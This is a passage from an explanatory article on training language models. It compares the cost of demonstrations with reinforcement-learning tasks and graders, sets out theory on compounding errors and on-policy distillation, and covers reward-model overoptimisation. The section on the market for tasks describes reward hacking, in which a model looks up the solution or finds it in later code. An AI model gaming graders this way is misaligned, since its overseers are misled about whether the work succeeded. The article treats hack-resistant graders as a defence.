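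AI models have also made demonstrations cheaper, which weakens the original argument for scoring. Lambert reports that models now write better example answers than most people can supply in quantity, so synthetic demonstrations have largely replaced human ones except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Synthetic data has been slower to replace human comparisons, which leading laboratories still regard as a competitive advantage. On the GDPval tasks, one attempt by GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, cost about $0.76. A developer who can use a stronger model therefore saves little by avoiding demonstrations. The saving remains for whoever trains the strongest model, because there is no better model to copy.

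### The market for tasks and graders

As training moved from chat to tasks that a program can check, the main expense moved from labels to the tasks themselves. In early 2026, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI published Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at leading laboratories, newer AI companies, and start-ups that sell reinforcement learning environments. An environment is the setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, and each task adds a prompt and a grader.

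Several interviewees said a task costs between $200 and $2,000. Complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but rarely do. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that a replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one person mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

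Much of this money pays for a grader that the model can't fool. Interviewees said the most important mark of quality was resistance to reward hacking, which one founder said takes "many many iterations" to achieve. A model might hack the reward by looking up the solution or finding it in a later version of the code. A founder said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. One researcher worried about contractors who quietly use language models to write the tasks.

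Buyers also want tasks of suitable difficulty. Several asked for a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible. The vendor can rule that out by having another person solve it without seeing the solution, but then someone still has to do the expert's work, though only to test the task.

The computing can cost more than the task. Barber and Denain quote an estimate of about $2,400 per task from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They work at Mechanize, a company that sells environments, and they use the figure to argue that laboratories should buy more expensive tasks. Their calculation runs as follows:

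$$500{,}000 \text{ tokens} \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} \times 64 \text{ rollouts} = \$480 \text{ per run}$$

Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. This total assumes rollouts of the length forecast for the following year. In the company's experience at the time, rollouts averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives $96 per run and $480 over five. The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat this as the income a laboratory gives up by training instead of selling the computing, so the laboratory's actual expense could be lower. The number of runs is also an assumption. The $2,400 is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for long tasks, but too high for short ones.

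### One score for thousands of tokens

Scoring needs so much computing partly because a score says so little. SFT trains on every token of a demonstration, while a pass-or-fail grader returns a single verdict on a whole rollout. If the model passes with probability *p*, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 2% it is 0.14, because a failure that everyone expected reveals almost nothing. A group of 64 rollouts at a 2% pass rate yields about 9 bits in all.

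Toby Ord compares the information in a score with that in pretraining in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that predicting the next token supplies about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A rollout on a hard problem runs to 10,000 tokens or more, and one on a long agent task may exceed a million. The score therefore carries roughly ten thousand to a million times less information per token than next-token prediction.

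Applied to fine-tuning, Ord's figure implies that a 10,000-token demonstration contains up to 30,000 bits, while a scored rollout of the same length provides at most 1. But most of the demonstration's bits may concern wording, and a demonstration contains far fewer if it resembles what the model would have written. The score shows whether an attempt succeeded, which is nearly always relevant. Ord similarly notes that text on the web varies in value. He adds that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that credit for partial success can raise the limit for scoring.

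The cost of sampling is easier to estimate. A model that passes 2% of the time needs 50 rollouts on average for one success. If each rollout costs $7.50, as Erdil and colleagues assume for rollouts of 500,000 tokens, a success costs $375, slightly more than the $361 it costs to have the GDPval expert do the task. At a pass rate of 50%, a success costs $15. At 2%, even a group of 64 rollouts has a 27% chance of containing no success. This shortage of successes is a mild form of the cold-start problem, and it gives buyers a financial reason for their minimum pass rate.

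The difference is smaller in actual training runs than the counts of bits suggest. The largest InstructGPT model needed 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, about twelve times as much. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Both amounts were small compared with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

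*On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines, a company that sells tools for training models, gives a more recent comparison. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models used 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on a mathematics test from 55.0% to 67.6%. With on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token of the learner's own text, they reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Denser feedback cut the computation about tenfold, but the method requires a teacher that is already good at the task.

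Copying the teacher's finished answers (SFT) would take far more compute. Thinking Machines estimates that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to bring a similar model to 70%, after 400,000 had brought it to 60%. That would take about as much compute as the reinforcement learning did. The estimate extends a trend line well beyond the data, so it may be wrong by a lot. Still, it is a reason not to treat bits per token as a measure of value, since demonstrations supply thousands of times more of them than reinforcement learning does, yet SFT would save no compute.

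### A budget for one expert task

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on one average GDPval task. The budget below rests on these assumptions:

- An expert writes a demonstration for $361, and a second expert checks it for $86.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes 64 answers per run at $0.76 each, the price of a GPT-5 attempt, for a total of $49. A version with long answers uses the $480 from Erdil and colleagues.
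- An automated grader costs $1,000, which is within the range that Barber and Denain report. Running it costs nothing. The price also covers the prompt, which the demonstration budget leaves out.
- An expert who scores answers by hand spends $86 on each. This is probably too high, because later answers to the same task are quicker to judge.
- The cost of updating the weights is left out for both methods.

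| Method | People or grader | Model's answers, per run | Total for one run | Total for five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checked demonstration | $447 | none | $447 | $447 |
| Experts score 64 answers | $5,504 per run | $49 | $5,553 | $27,765 |
| Automated grader, 64 answers | $1,000 | $49 | $1,049 | $1,245 |
| Automated grader, 64 long answers | $1,000 | $480 | $1,480 | $3,400 |

In the first run alone, having experts score every answer costs twelve times as much as one demonstration. Judging is cheaper than writing only if people judge a small sample and a reward model or program scores the rest.

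With an automated grader, the comparison depends on the grader's price. A $200 grader brings the total for five runs to $445, almost exactly the cost of one checked demonstration, while a $2,000 grader brings it to $2,245. The number of demonstrations matters just as much. Three checked demonstrations cost $1,341, more than five runs with a $1,000 grader. Hou and colleagues used eight answers per problem before SFT caught up with reinforcement learning. Eight from experts would cost $3,576, but theirs came from models, and nobody has shown how many human-written answers would have the same effect.

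A developer can also use judging to produce demonstrations. A model drafts the work and tries again until an expert reviewer accepts a draft. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's 39% of the time. If they accept drafts at that rate, each accepted draft costs ($0.76 + $86)/0.39, or about $222, compared with $361 for an expert to write one. Patwardhan and colleagues make the same calculation for office work.

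A better model would lower the price further, but not below the cost of one review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates a similar limit on time. Review takes 27% as long as the expert's own work, so a process that reviews every draft can be at most about 3.7 times as fast as the expert working alone, however good the model becomes, unless reviewing speeds up. The paper also notes that the GDPval calculation assumes reviewers make no mistakes.

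### Fixed costs and repeated costs

A budget for a single task is unfair to scoring, because one evaluator can often serve many tasks. Let *F* be the cost of building whatever the tasks share, *g* the extra cost of a grader for each task, *k* the number of rollouts, *s* the cost of sampling and scoring one, *n* the number of demonstrations a task would need, and *d* the price of each. Scoring becomes cheaper once the number of tasks *N* satisfies

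$$N > \frac{F}{nd - g - ks}$$

provided the bottom of the fraction is positive. Take a website replica at $20,000, graders at $200 per task, one run at $49 and one demonstration at $447. The threshold is 20,000/198, or about 101 tasks, which is realistic for a replica that supports hundreds. If each grader costs $400, the bottom of the fraction is negative, and scoring never becomes cheaper however many tasks the developer adds.

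Mathematics problems with known answers are a favourable case. *F* and *g* are both small because the problems need no simulated website and one short program can check them all. A chat model has a high *F*, as with Meta's estimated $8 million, but its reward model can then score answers to any number of new prompts. In both cases, nobody has to be paid to write an answer to each prompt. Part of that saving is spent on computing for the rollouts and, with a reward model, on fresh comparisons whenever the model changes.

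For custom tasks in offices or software companies, *g* is large. The expert who would have written the answer instead writes the task, tests the grader and repairs it each time a model finds a way around it. This takes the same kind of skill, and at 2026 prices it often costs more per task than a demonstration. For the extra money, the developer gets a grader that can score new attempts as the model improves.

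Demonstrations remain cheaper when the tasks are few and each needs its own grader, when a stronger model can supply the answers, or when the program that generates the tasks also generates the solutions, as in Sagtani and Garg's experiment. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees had seen the use of SFT grow for tasks that combine reasoning with software tools. SFT needs only one good example of the work, while reinforcement learning needs a reliable grader and attempts that differ in quality. Barber and Denain conclude that SFT is more practical where good examples are easy to produce and either a reliable grader or varied attempts are hard to get.

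## Do errors compound when a model continues its own text?

Advocates of scoring expect it to reduce exposure bias as well as save the cost of written answers, because the model is trained while continuing its own text. A model trained only on demonstrations may write a token that no demonstrator would have written, and it then has to continue from there. How much harm this does depends on how serious a mistake is and on whether the model can reproduce its demonstrators' behaviour at all.

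### One error in a thousand tokens

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) limits how much loss a policy can add through errors in copying a demonstrator. It assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and that in situations taken from the demonstrations, the policy acts differently with probability ε on average. A task lasts *T* steps, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1.

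1. Up to its first mistake, the policy meets exactly the situations the demonstrator would have met, so the measured error rate applies.
2. The chance that the policy has made a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of the error rates up to that step, which is at most *T*ε.
3. After a mistake, the policy may be in a situation that no demonstration covers. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step.

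Each of the *T* steps therefore adds at most *T*ε to the expected cost, which gives

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J* is the expected total cost, π* is the demonstrator and π̂ is the policy. Doubling the length of a task can quadruple the damage.

In text, the steps are tokens. If the model errs independently on each token and the first error spoils everything from there on, the expected number of spoiled tokens is

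$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;=\; T - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\Big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\Big)$$

The sum on the left appears in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020). For each token *t*, it multiplies the chance that the first error falls there by the number of tokens from *t* through the end. With an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, the sum is 1,000 − 999 × 0.6323, or about 368.

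| Length of the answer | Tokens lost if one error spoils the rest | Tokens lost if each error spoils one token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 10 |

Lengthening the answer from 100 tokens to 1,000 multiplies the loss in the middle column by 75, close to the hundredfold growth that the bound allows. At 10,000 tokens, most of the answer is already spoiled. If answers get ten times longer, the error rate has to fall tenfold to keep the share of spoiled tokens constant.

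The last column assumes that the model can recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that the extra error is then at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total error if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* at 1, an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 tokens adds at most one wrong token. But ε is the error rate in situations that the model itself reaches, and a low error rate on the demonstrations does not guarantee a low one there.

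Errors can compound even in a trivial task. Suppose a model only has to keep repeating a digit, 0 or 1, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of miscopying its last digit each time. After the first slip, every digit is wrong until a second slip undoes it. On average, 284 of 1,000 digits are wrong, according to a formula that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen.

### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

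A driver who never leaves the lane can't demonstrate how to get back into it, but can tell a learner who has drifted out which way to steer. Ross and colleagues based their remedy on this idea, a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) that works in rounds.

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
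3. The demonstrator goes through the situations the policy reached and gives the right action for each.
4. The program adds these corrections to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

At the end, the program keeps the policy that does best in validation. The number of rounds it needs is roughly proportional to *uT*, and the final cost exceeds the demonstrator's by about *uT*ε. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. It did better than earlier methods on both. DAgger never scores a finished performance, so it shows that a learner can train on its own behaviour without an evaluator.

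Consulting the demonstrator helps only where recovery is possible. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method that does so can beat plain copying by more than a constant factor. In that case, the learner sometimes reaches a situation that did not appear in training. It has no information about what the demonstrator would do there or where each action leads, and a wrong choice ruins the rest of the task.

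Their limit on the loss is proportional to the number of possible situations, which makes it useless for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an answer can begin with ten billion different pairs of tokens, and each pair counts as a separate situation. Language models work only because they apply what they learn from one beginning to others, so a useful theory has to account for that.

### Why text may be different

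Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that exposure bias fundamentally limits models that write one token at a time, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

The classical bound is a weak basis for that conclusion. It counts every departure from the demonstrator as an error, but many different sentences can continue an answer equally well. It also assumes the same error rate for longer answers, although longer demonstrations contain more to learn from.

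Comparisons with robots can also exaggerate the danger of compounding errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when actions are continuous quantities such as forces, small errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task, even if the physical system is stable and the demonstrator's behaviour is simple. When actions are discrete, as tokens are, the growth is at most polynomial.

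### When length does no harm

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that under certain conditions an answer's length need not matter. They start from the log-loss that SFT already uses. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so minimising the loss token by token also makes the complete demonstrations as likely as possible. Standard statistical results describe how quickly such a fit improves with more data.

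Let Π be the set of models that training can choose from, and suppose that one of them behaves exactly like the demonstrator. After *n* demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The Hellinger distance *D*_H measures how much two probability distributions over whole answers differ. On any quality score between 0 and 1, the trained model's average is at most *D*_H below the demonstrator's. With 1,000 candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and δ at 0.01, *D*_H is at most 0.048. This limit doesn't depend on answer length, so it is the same for 100 tokens and for 100,000. For neural networks, a measure of the network's complexity replaces the number of candidates in the formula.

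The result is consistent with the classical bound because here the error rate falls as demonstrations get longer. Suppose a demonstrator always writes the same answer to a prompt, and a candidate model errs on one token in 1,000. The candidate will differ from 63% of demonstrations that are 1,000 tokens long. Its chance of matching ten of them is about one in 22,000, so training soon rules it out. With 100-token demonstrations, the same candidate would differ from only 10%, so training would take more demonstrations to rule it out.

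The guarantee holds only if the model can match the demonstrator, the whole answer gets a single score, and the model uses the same weights at every position, as language models do. If each token has its own reward instead, the possible loss grows with the answer's length, and it can grow quadratically if the demonstrator varies their answers.

Foster and colleagues checked the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the same number of demonstrations, longer tasks caused no extra loss, and performance in the Atari game improved slightly with length. In simplified tests on text, length made little difference, though the pattern was less clear.

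They also prove that asking the demonstrator for corrections, as DAgger does, brings no general advantage under these conditions. But they think DAgger probably does help in practice, for reasons that the usual assumptions leave out.

### When the model can't match the demonstrator

Rohatgi and colleagues drop the assumption that some available model behaves exactly like the demonstrator. Suppose the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of *d*² from the demonstrator. They construct cases in which next-token training ends up with a model whose squared distance is of the order of

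$$\min(1,\; d^2\,T)$$

If *d*² is 0.0001, this is 0.01 for answers of 100 tokens and 1 for answers of 10,000 tokens. A value of 1 guarantees nothing. The best model would have been nearly as good as the demonstrator at either length, but training did not select it.

The log-loss is part of the cause because it has no upper limit. If a model gives even one demonstration a probability of zero, its loss is infinite, however good the model is on everything else. Rohatgi and colleagues modify the loss to reduce such effects, but they prove that no loss that adds up over tokens, including those in DAgger and similar methods, can avoid growth in proportion to *T*. A different statistical procedure avoids it but takes too much computation to run. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth entirely, even for a simple family of models.

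Taken literally, the assumption of Rohatgi and colleagues fits language models better. No network reproduces everything its human demonstrators do, and a small model can't reproduce everything a large teacher does. Demonstrators also know or look up facts that the model can't access, as in Goldberg's argument about invented answers. The clearest exception is a student with the same architecture as its teacher, since it could have the same weights.

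But the theorem describes a worst case. It shows that errors can grow with length when the model falls short of the demonstrator. Finding out how much they grow in a given model takes experiments.

### Recovering without an eraser

Swamy and colleagues objected that practice on its own mistakes helps a model recover only if the model can backtrack. Their objection concerns *u* in the bound *uT*ε, which measures how much harm a mistake does. If a user asks for a sorted list and the third item is out of place, nothing the model writes afterwards repairs the list. If only the final result of a calculation counts, correcting a wrong step takes just some extra tokens. The objection holds for errors that remain in the finished product, but is weaker for errors in intermediate steps that nobody scores.

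Practice can also help when the model doesn't backtrack, by lowering ε. After an odd sentence, a model that has trained on such sentences may be less likely to write another or start repeating itself.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, train models to correct themselves. A student model writes an answer step by step while a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each step. When that likelihood falls below a threshold, the program looks back for the step where it dropped most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before that step. The training example contains the student's faulty text, a transition and the teacher's correction, so the student learns how to move from an error to a correction. Fine-tuning three students on such examples improved their reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

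The researchers send the program back because they think a teacher gives poor guidance on flawed text that it would never have written itself. They call this reversed exposure bias, and it would also apply to DAgger's demonstrators. Some of their evidence is weak. They report that the student gives its own tokens higher probabilities than the teacher does, but this holds on average for any text a student writes, because the average log ratio of the student's probabilities to the teacher's is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. They also find that the teacher's predictions on the student's text diverge further from its predictions on its own text as answers get longer. That fits their claim, but two different texts would diverge anyway.

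### A teacher instead of a score

To separate the effect of the model's own text from that of the evaluator, researchers need a method that uses the text without the evaluator. The method still needs some signal for which parts of the text to change, because fine-tuning the model on everything it writes would, on average, leave it unchanged.

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model does so for every token, and nobody scores the finished answer. The student writes an answer *y*, and training minimises

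$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the logarithm of the ratio is 3.9, and training makes the student less likely to write that token there. The method is close to DAgger with a language model as the demonstrator, so no person has to correct thousands of tokens.

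Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, used it on models whose design keeps them from matching their teacher. They compressed small language models to fewer than three bits per weight, which left them able to solve almost nothing. They then trained the compressed models to match the original models' token probabilities on a fixed set of texts. Averaged over three Qwen3 models and two levels of compression, this restored the following shares of the original scores.

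| Test | Typical length of the original model's answer | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | no text generated | 86% |
| MBPP (programming) | about 130 tokens | 59% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | about 130 tokens | 56% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | about 410 tokens | 27% |
| AMC23 (harder competition mathematics) | about 3,200 tokens | 16% |

The pattern looks like compounding, but the tests with longer answers are also harder. The multiple-choice scores in the first row also overstate what the compressed models can do, because guessing earns points. Before any repair, these models kept between 56% and 76% of the original multiple-choice score while scoring zero on every other test.

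The smallest model's behaviour is better evidence. On MATH-500, 95% of its answers hit the length limit, compared with 27% for the original model, and 70% ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12%. The two models finished answers at similar rates for the first few dozen tokens and diverged after that, as we would expect if errors compound.

Further training on the compressed models' own answers cut the repetition to 17% and raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%. Across four models, MATH-500 scores rose from an average of 35% of the original score to 70%. The same number of extra updates on the fixed texts helped much less.

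That stage also rewarded correct answers, however, so it was not pure distillation. On GSM8K, the smallest compressed model finished with 43.1%, slightly above the original's 41.6%. Undoing the damage from compression would not raise a model above its original score, so this one probably learned something new, either from the reward or from its teacher, which in this one case was a larger model.

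### Tuned demonstrations catch up

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, October 2026) provides a cleaner comparison of on-policy distillation and SFT. Developers now often train several specialists from one starting model with reinforcement learning, then combine their skills in a single student. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use on-policy distillation for the second step, while Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 uses SFT on the specialists' answers. The paper compares the two methods on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The learning rate was tuned separately for each method, and SFT used only the specialists' successful answers.

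SFT and on-policy distillation performed about equally well. For Qwen3-8B, SFT recovered 98.2% of the specialists' gains in mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and on-policy distillation recovered 97.9%. On three agent tasks, SFT recovered 99.0% and on-policy distillation 99.3%. But on-policy distillation used 383 GPU-hours on the first set of tasks, while SFT used 26, not counting the one-off computing needed to generate the specialists' answers. Most of the difference was time spent generating the student's text.

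Xie and colleagues then repeated four earlier comparisons, Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD, all of which had favoured on-policy distillation.

| Comparison | SFT, published | On-policy, published | SFT, repeated | On-policy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| SKD | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| TCOD | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| ReOPD | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

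On-policy distillation stayed ahead in all four, but the largest lead shrank from 34.3 points to 2.8. In three of the four, the researchers tuned the methods on the same tests they reported, so the scores may be too high. The result is still a strong reason to be cautious about earlier claims. In their main study, a poorly chosen learning rate alone lowered the SFT validation score by up to 11.3 points.

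Using the checker to keep only successful answers raised SFT's recovery by 6.5 to 7 points, but raised that of the on-policy distillation methods by at most 1.6. Demonstrations can replace the student's own text if someone first filters out the bad ones.

Foster and colleagues' work would lead us to expect this tie, since the students had the same architecture as their teachers. Xie and colleagues also tried teachers with 8 billion parameters and a student with 1.7 billion, which can't copy them exactly. SFT still recovered 99.3% of the teachers' gains on the agent tasks, against 73.3% for on-policy distillation, though it should have done worse if compounding were the main problem. But on tasks outside the training, the SFT student lost 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for the on-policy student.

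A model can also learn from its own text using a checker instead of a teacher. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model write answers, then fine-tuned it on those that were both correct and short. Its average answer shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%. The researchers attribute most of the gain to training on the model's own text. This form of supervised fine-tuning amounts to reinforcement learning with a weight of 1 for answers that pass the check and 0 for the rest.

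### Learning without forgetting

The losses outside the training tasks are an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task gets worse at old ones. Several experiments suggest that training a model on its own text reduces this forgetting, which would be a benefit separate from any effect on compounding errors.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used either reinforcement learning or SFT to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated skills. They tried dozens of settings for each method and used no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left those skills almost unchanged, but SFT damaged them, and the damage grew as performance on the new task improved.

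To find the cause, they compared four methods on the science questions. The methods differ in whose text the model trains on and whether it also learns from wrong answers.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Text from elsewhere | SFT: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

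Learning from wrong answers made little difference, so the benefit came from the model's own text. Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the model from its starting point. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers produces a model that gives the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is ln 2.5, or 0.9 nats, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Demonstrations that always use the second answer produce a model with the same accuracy but a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

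In a small image-recognition task, the divergence predicted forgetting almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.96) whichever method the researchers used, but it did less well in language models (*R*² = 0.71). Both figures use the divergence averaged over the starting model's answers, not the trained model's, though both versions worked well in the image task. The image task also showed that a model can avoid forgetting without training on its own answers. When the researchers calculated the set of correct labels closest to the starting model and used them for SFT, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

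*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. After SFT on an arithmetic game, Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on the game but lost 36.4 points on average on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty rarely changed the result. A simpler algorithm with no advantage estimate produced smaller gains than GRPO but almost as little forgetting.

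The researchers offer an explanation based on a simulation with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT has to cover all the demonstrated answers, and it takes some of the probability it needs from the old curve. Training on the model's own text can move the new curve without changing the old one. This advantage depends on having two curves. With only one curve, training on the model's own text destroyed slightly more of the old knowledge than SFT did.

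*Retaining by Doing* disputes the rule that divergence predicts forgetting, which did not always hold in its experiments. One result is hard to reconcile with the argument from *RL's Razor*. The researchers fine-tuned models on correct answers that the same models had written before training. In theory, this leads to the nearest model that is always right, yet the models forgot a great deal. This may be because repeated training on a fixed sample pulls the model towards those particular answers rather than towards the distribution they came from. Forgetting nearly disappeared when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

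Part of the damage from SFT also depends on the learning rate. Making it ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task. Neither study tested models near the size of current leading ones.

### The mismatches that remain

In use, a model reads prompts, users' replies and tool outputs as well as its own text. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues and the analysis by Rohatgi and colleagues both assume that the prompts in use resemble those in training. If a user pastes in an unfamiliar kind of document, or a search tool returns an error message that never occurred in training, the model is in a new situation before it starts its reply.

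Suppose 5% of conversations are unfamiliar to a model, and it errs on one token in 50 in those and one in 1,000 in the rest. The unfamiliar conversations then contain just over half of its errors. Sampling more answers to familiar prompts does not directly reduce those errors, whether a teacher or an evaluator judges the answers. A reward model is likewise less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

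Xie and colleagues tested whether a student needs to use live tools during training. In one version, the student wrote its own replies but always continued from recorded conversations between a specialist and the tools. For Qwen3-8B on the three agent tasks, the student recovered 97.8% of the specialists' gains this way, compared with 99.3% with live tools. Recordings are therefore nearly as good when the tools stay the same, but the test does not show what happens when a tool changes.

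Even the text that developers call on-policy may not come from exactly the model they are updating. One program usually generates the answers and another calculates the updates, and because they round numbers differently, they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Suppose these probabilities differ by 0.1% on each token of a 10,000-token answer. If the differences are random, most cancel, and the two probabilities for the whole answer differ by about 10%. If the differences are all in the same direction, the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 22,000.

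In the compression experiments, Chen and colleagues generated answers with the same low-precision arithmetic the model would use after release, but applied the updates to a more precise copy of the weights. This let the student train on the errors that compression causes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a common 16-bit number format discarded many of the small weight changes from reinforcement learning, although training in a 32-bit format did not improve performance.

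GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, so by the later updates the model has changed since it wrote them. This delay can grow on long tasks, because the program that calculates updates may not wait for every rollout to finish. The results on forgetting suggest that some delay does little harm, since generating new answers once per pass through the data was enough. But those runs trained only on correct answers. Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, and if the answers are old, some of the training corrects mistakes the current model no longer makes.

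## How far can a reward model be optimised before answers get worse?

Reinforcement learning keeps changing the text a model writes, while the reward model that scores it usually stays the same. To find when over-optimisation begins, researchers have to judge answers from many stages of many training runs, and paying people to do this is expensive.

### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model instead of people to judge answers. Their design has four steps.

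1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as true quality. They called it the gold model.
2. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept a tenth for testing.
3. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
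4. They optimised a policy against one proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and had the gold model score the resulting answers. The gold scores had no influence on the optimisation.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why the gold model is much larger than the proxies. Human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the size difference imitates that. Later researchers have mostly kept this design but used different models.

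### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, true quality followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Here *a* reflects how much the optimisation helps at first, and *b* how strongly the proxy's errors pull quality back down. The researchers chose these formulas by trying several on their data, so we would expect a good fit. But they chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

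For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*. The gain peaks at *a*²/(4*b*) when *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so each distance corresponds to a number of samples. The figures below use *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2.

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
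| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. A hundred samples give 94% of the largest possible gain, and 60,000 still give 93%. With a proxy this good, doing serious harm would take more samples than anyone could practically draw.

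For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* − *b* ln *d*, so the gain peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). The peak gain is *b* times that distance, and the gain falls to zero 2.72 times as far out. The coefficients come from separate fits, so the values from the best-of-n example don't carry over. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when *d* = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and falls to zero at 55 nats. Because *b* is in the exponent, small improvements in the proxy have a large effect. Lowering *b* to 0.4 moves the peak out to 20 nats and raises the gain there to 1.79.

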